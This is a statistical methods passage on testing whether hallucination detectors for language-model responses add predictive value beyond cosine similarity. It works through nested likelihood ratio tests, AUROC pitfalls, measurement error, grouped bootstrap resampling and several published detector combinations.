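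The more useful measure is the detector's incremental value, which is how much it improves prediction once similarity is known. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a new blood test improves on known risk factors. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) write in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that a new predictor adds information only if it is associated with the outcome given the existing predictors. A detector therefore adds information only if its scores tend to differ between hallucinated and supported responses with the same similarity.

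### An example with two scores

Suppose a cosine distance $d$ and a detector's score $s$ are both normally distributed with variance 1 in each class. Hallucinated responses average 1.2 higher than supported ones on $d$ and 0.9 higher on $s$. The AUROC of such a score is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.738, lower than the distance's 0.802.

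What the detector adds depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two scores within each class. Part of $s$ is predictable from $d$, and subtracting that part leaves $s - \rho d$. This remainder is uncorrelated with $d$ within each class, has a variance of $1-\rho^2$, and has class means that are $0.9 - 1.2\rho$ apart. For independent normal scores, the squared separations (each in units of the score's own standard deviation) add up, so the best combination of the two scores has

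$$\Delta^2 = 1.2^2 + \frac{(0.9-1.2\rho)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.75, the numerator is zero. The combined separation stays at 1.2 and the AUROC at 0.802, so the detector adds nothing. If $\rho$ is 0, then $\Delta^2 = 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25$, so the separation is 1.5 and the AUROC rises to 0.856. The detector's own AUROC is 0.738 in both cases, so comparing it with the AUROC of similarity alone doesn't show whether the detector adds anything.

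| Correlation within each class | Combined separation | Combined AUROC | Detector's AUROC at equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.856 | 0.738 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.830 | 0.669 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.811 | 0.597 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.802 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.815 | 0.385 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.843 | 0.293 |

The gain returns at correlations above 0.75, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a detector is redundant. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) describes the same pattern for medical tests. The second test adds nothing when its separation equals the correlation times the first test's separation, and adds something on either side of that point.

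At a correlation of 0.95, the best combination is proportional to $d - 0.70s$. Subtracting the detector's score helps by cancelling noise that the two scores share. Even a score with a separation of 0, which is worthless alone, would raise the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.900 at a correlation of 0.75.

Response length could be such a score. On length-matched data, length has an AUROC of 0.5, but it may still affect the cosine, so a model that includes both can correct the cosine for length. A detector that only measured length would then seem to add something to similarity. Length therefore belongs in the comparison model even when the data are length-matched.

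### Tests and their assumptions

The most direct test fits two models that predict the label $z$, which is 1 for a hallucinated response. One uses similarity alone and the other adds the detector's score:

$$\log\frac{P(z=1)}{P(z=0)} = f(d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(z=1)}{P(z=0)} = f(d) + \beta s$$

The first model is a special case of the second (they are nested), so a likelihood ratio test can compare them. The test doubles the improvement in log-likelihood and compares it with what chance would produce. With one added coefficient, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the responses are independent and that $f$ can take the shape of the real relationship. The detector also has to score responses it didn't train on, because it may have memorised its training labels.

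Testing the difference between the two models' AUROCs works much worse than a likelihood ratio test, although the two seem equivalent. Vickers and colleagues simulated studies of 500 patients with two uncorrelated predictors. When the second predictor was useless, the standard AUROC test gave a significant result in less than 0.6% of simulations, when it should have done so in 5%. When both predictors separated the classes by 0.3, the likelihood ratio test detected the second predictor's contribution in about 91% of simulations, and the AUROC test did so in 36%. *Testing the incremental predictive accuracy of new markers* (2013) also strongly advises against using ROC methods on nested models' predictions for this purpose.

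These simulations fitted and tested the models on the same data. An AUROC gain on held-out data still describes well how much a detector adds, but its size depends on the baseline. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* notes that a significant predictor may barely raise an AUROC that is already high. The uncorrelated detector in the example raises a baseline AUROC of 0.802 by 0.054, but would raise a baseline of 0.95 by only 0.011.

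#### AUROC within similarity bands

Researchers can also compute the detector's AUROC within each similarity band, without balancing the classes or modeling how similarity relates to the label. They can then average the results, weighting each band by its number of hallucinated responses. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes a statistical software package, credits Janes and Pepe (2009) with the continuous version of this average, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve.

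The bands have to be narrow. Suppose the detector in the example output only the cosine distance, and a researcher split the responses into two bands at the midpoint between the class means. Distances vary a lot within each band, so the detector would still have an AUROC of about 0.69 in each. It would appear to add information to the distance, even though its output is identical to the distance.

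Narrow bands soon contain too few responses, especially with several similarities. Five bands for each of four similarities make 625 combinations. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) warns that stratifying may be impractical for continuous variables, and a regression is usually the better choice then.

A detector can also have a good average because it does well on responses far from the reference, while doing no better than chance on the closest ones, where one-fact errors are likely to be. The result for this top band matters most, so it is worth reporting separately.

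#### Correlation within each class

The within-class correlation is quick to compute and helps explain the other results. It has to be computed separately for supported and hallucinated responses. In the example with $\rho = 0$, the correlation over all responses would be 0.21 if the classes were equally common, only because both scores are higher for hallucinated responses.

The correlation means little until it is compared with the ratio of the two separations, here 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. This comparison assumes that the scores are roughly normal, with the same spread and correlation in both classes. If the detector and the distance agreed closely on supported responses but were unrelated on hallucinated ones, a large disagreement between them would be a sign of hallucination that a single correlation or a linear model would miss.

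### Which similarities to include

The comparison model should use a flexible $f$, such as a smooth curve fitted in pieces. In the earlier example with equal means and different spreads, a detector that computed only the distance from the mean similarity would raise a linear model's AUROC from 0.5 to almost 0.8, but would not improve a flexible curve's AUROC.

The model should also include every similarity that the objection names. A detector that computes the Semantic Grounding Index, for example, would probably add something to either of its two angles alone. It would add nothing to a model that could combine both angles freely. A good starting list is:

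- the cosine between response and passage
- the cosine between response and question
- the average and lowest of the response sentences' best matches
- the response's length.

A detector's estimated contribution depends on how researchers build the comparison model. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, added a blood test to a model for predicting deep vein thrombosis in three ways: keeping the existing model as it was, refitting its individual predictors, and building a new model from a selection of them. The blood test's estimated value differed between the three. For hallucination detectors, using a similarity cut-off from another dataset would make the detector's contribution look larger than it is. Researchers should fit the similarity-only model and the model that adds the detector to the same data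 and judge both on held-out responses, because flexible models overfit easily.

#### Measurement error

A significant gain can also appear because the comparison model measures similarity imprecisely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, give the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link, but when they controlled for people's noisy ratings of the heat instead, a spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulated datasets.

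More data makes this worse, because the leftover association is easier to detect in a larger sample. In one set of calculations, each measure had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance reflected what it was supposed to measure. The false positive rate was 7% with 30 observations and 25% with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger sample were much weaker.

Suppose a detector and a cosine distance both measure the same underlying similarity, which separates the classes by 1.2 within-class standard deviations. If each has a reliability of 0.8 within classes and their errors are independent, each has an AUROC of 0.776. Combining them cancels some of the error and raises the AUROC to 0.788. The detector therefore has incremental value even though it measures only similarity.

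Measurement error matters if the objection is about semantic similarity in general, because every cosine is an imperfect measure of that similarity. It doesn't arise if the objection is only that a detector uses nothing but the cosine from its own encoder, which researchers can compute exactly.

A practical check is to add distances from other encoders to the comparison model. In the example, using four such distances instead of one reduces the detector's gain from 0.012 to about 0.001. The gain would shrink more slowly with real encoders, because they make some of the same errors. A gain that keeps shrinking as encoders are added suggests that the detector is mainly a better measure of similarity.

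None of these tests can establish whether similarity is a confound or a proxy. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same statistical test applies whether the control variable is a confounder, a step in the causal chain or a competing predictor.

### Published combinations

Few papers on hallucination detection combine a learned detector with similarity, and none of the three below runs the full nested comparison.

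Chundru and Biswas fitted a logistic regression to four features of each HaluEval response: their classifier's probability of hallucination, the average probability from 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off, the spread across those runs, and the cosine between response and context. The regression had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.978 for the 20-run average alone. They attribute the lower score to the cosine, which they consider near-random.

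The drop is too large to be chance, since with 4,500 test responses an AUROC this high has a standard error of about 0.002. But a regression should give a useless feature a weight close to zero. More likely, the classifier gives many responses probabilities very near 0 or 1, so tiny differences determine their ranking. If the weights were 8 for the probability and 0.5 for the cosine, a cosine difference of 0.3 would outweigh a probability difference of 0.01. That could reorder many responses without moving them across the cut-off, which would explain why accuracy was almost unchanged (0.931 against 0.932). The spread of the runs could have the same effect.

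In Chundru and Biswas's results, the cosine alone reaches 0.62 at best with a single cut-off direction, and adding the classifier's three features gives 0.960. The classifier therefore contains a lot of information that this cosine lacks, although on HaluEval much of it could be response length. Chundru and Biswas don't report a combination that leaves out only the cosine, so the cosine's contribution is unknown.

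Sinha's weighted combination of embedding distance, entailment and word overlap had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for entailment alone and 0.72 for embedding distance alone. If the three scores were normal and uncorrelated within each class, their combined AUROC would be roughly 0.87, so the scores probably share some information, although the estimate is rough because the entailment scores are far from normal. Entailment and word overlap clearly add to embedding distance here. The evidence that embedding distance adds to entailment is much weaker, because the 0.02 gain over entailment alone includes any contribution from word overlap and has no confidence interval.

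The AUROC was higher, but there were no fewer false alarms at 95% recall. An extra score can raise the AUROC by ranking easy cases better, but it reduces false alarms at high recall only if it detects hallucinated responses that the other scores miss.

#### The grouped bootstrap

Volodichev and colleagues have the best statistical method of the three, but they used it to test whether attention statistics improve a detector that already uses a language model's hidden states or output probabilities. They did not include similarity in the comparison, so their results don't show how much the detectors overlap with it.

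Their method accounts for the dependence between responses that share a reference, since a difficult passage can cause errors on all of them. For HaluBench, the researchers linked two contexts if at least 30% of the five-word sequences in the shorter one also appeared in the other. They grouped contexts connected by a chain of links and put each group entirely into the training, validation or test data.

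To test whether an addition changed F1, they randomly drew groups with replacement to form a new test set and recomputed the difference in F1 between the two detectors. They repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of resampled differences at least as far from the observed difference as the observed difference is from zero. The models and cut-offs stayed fixed, so the test doesn't cover variation from retraining.

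They tested each addition on 12 combinations of dataset and model. If the additions were useless and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, without letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. For example, if the two smallest p-values are 0.004 and 0.005, the corrected values are 0.048 and 0.055, so only the first stays significant.

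The number of test groups affects whether a gain is statistically significant. On HaluBench, which had 546 test groups, adding a richer set of attention features to hidden states raised F1 by 0.035 for one model, which was significant after correction (p = 0.027). On RAGTruth, which had 150 test groups, a larger gain of 0.044 was not significant (p = 0.201).

### A procedure for testing a new detector

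1. **State the objection in advance.** List the similarities, encoders and text pairs it refers to, and decide on the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.01 in AUROC.

2. **Choose the data.** Use ordinary model responses, a length-matched set, and pairs that differ in one fact. Avoid labels that come from similarity to a gold answer.

3. **Group near-duplicate references.** Keep each group in one split. The detector, the comparison models and the final test each need separate data.

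4. **Check the sample size.** In the two-score example with a correlation of 0.5, the detector raises the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.811. A likelihood ratio test needs about 350 independent responses, half of them hallucinated, to detect this 80% of the time. Grouping raises the number by a factor of roughly $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of responses per group and $r$ is the correlation between them. With six responses per reference and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so the test needs about 875 responses to 146 references.

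5. **Run the baselines.** Include cosine baselines with the detector's own encoder and a stronger one, a classifier trained on the response alone, and the detector retrained without the reference. A graph-based detector also needs a retrained version without edges.

6. **Fit the nested models.** Give both the same flexible function of similarities and length, and add the detector's score to one. On the test set, compare their log-likelihoods, AUROCs and false positive rates at the required recall. Compute confidence intervals by resampling groups, and correct for the number of datasets and detectors tested.

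7. **Look inside the result.** Report the detector's AUROC within similarity bands, especially the top one, and its correlation with similarity in each class. Then add more encoders to the comparison model and see whether the gain shrinks.

The table sets out which results would support or count against each strength of the objection.

| Claim | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
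| The detector ranks responses by one cosine | The two rankings match on every test set | The detector reliably reverses some pairs |
| Its score is some function of the listed similarities | A flexible model predicts the score almost perfectly on new responses | The score changes while all the listed similarities stay the same |
| It adds nothing useful to similarity | The whole confidence interval for the gain is below the smallest gain that matters | The whole interval is above that gain, even with more encoders and length included |

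A gain that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself support the last claim. If the smallest important gain is 0.01, an interval from −0.002 to 0.006 would support the claim, but an interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would only mean that the test set was too small.
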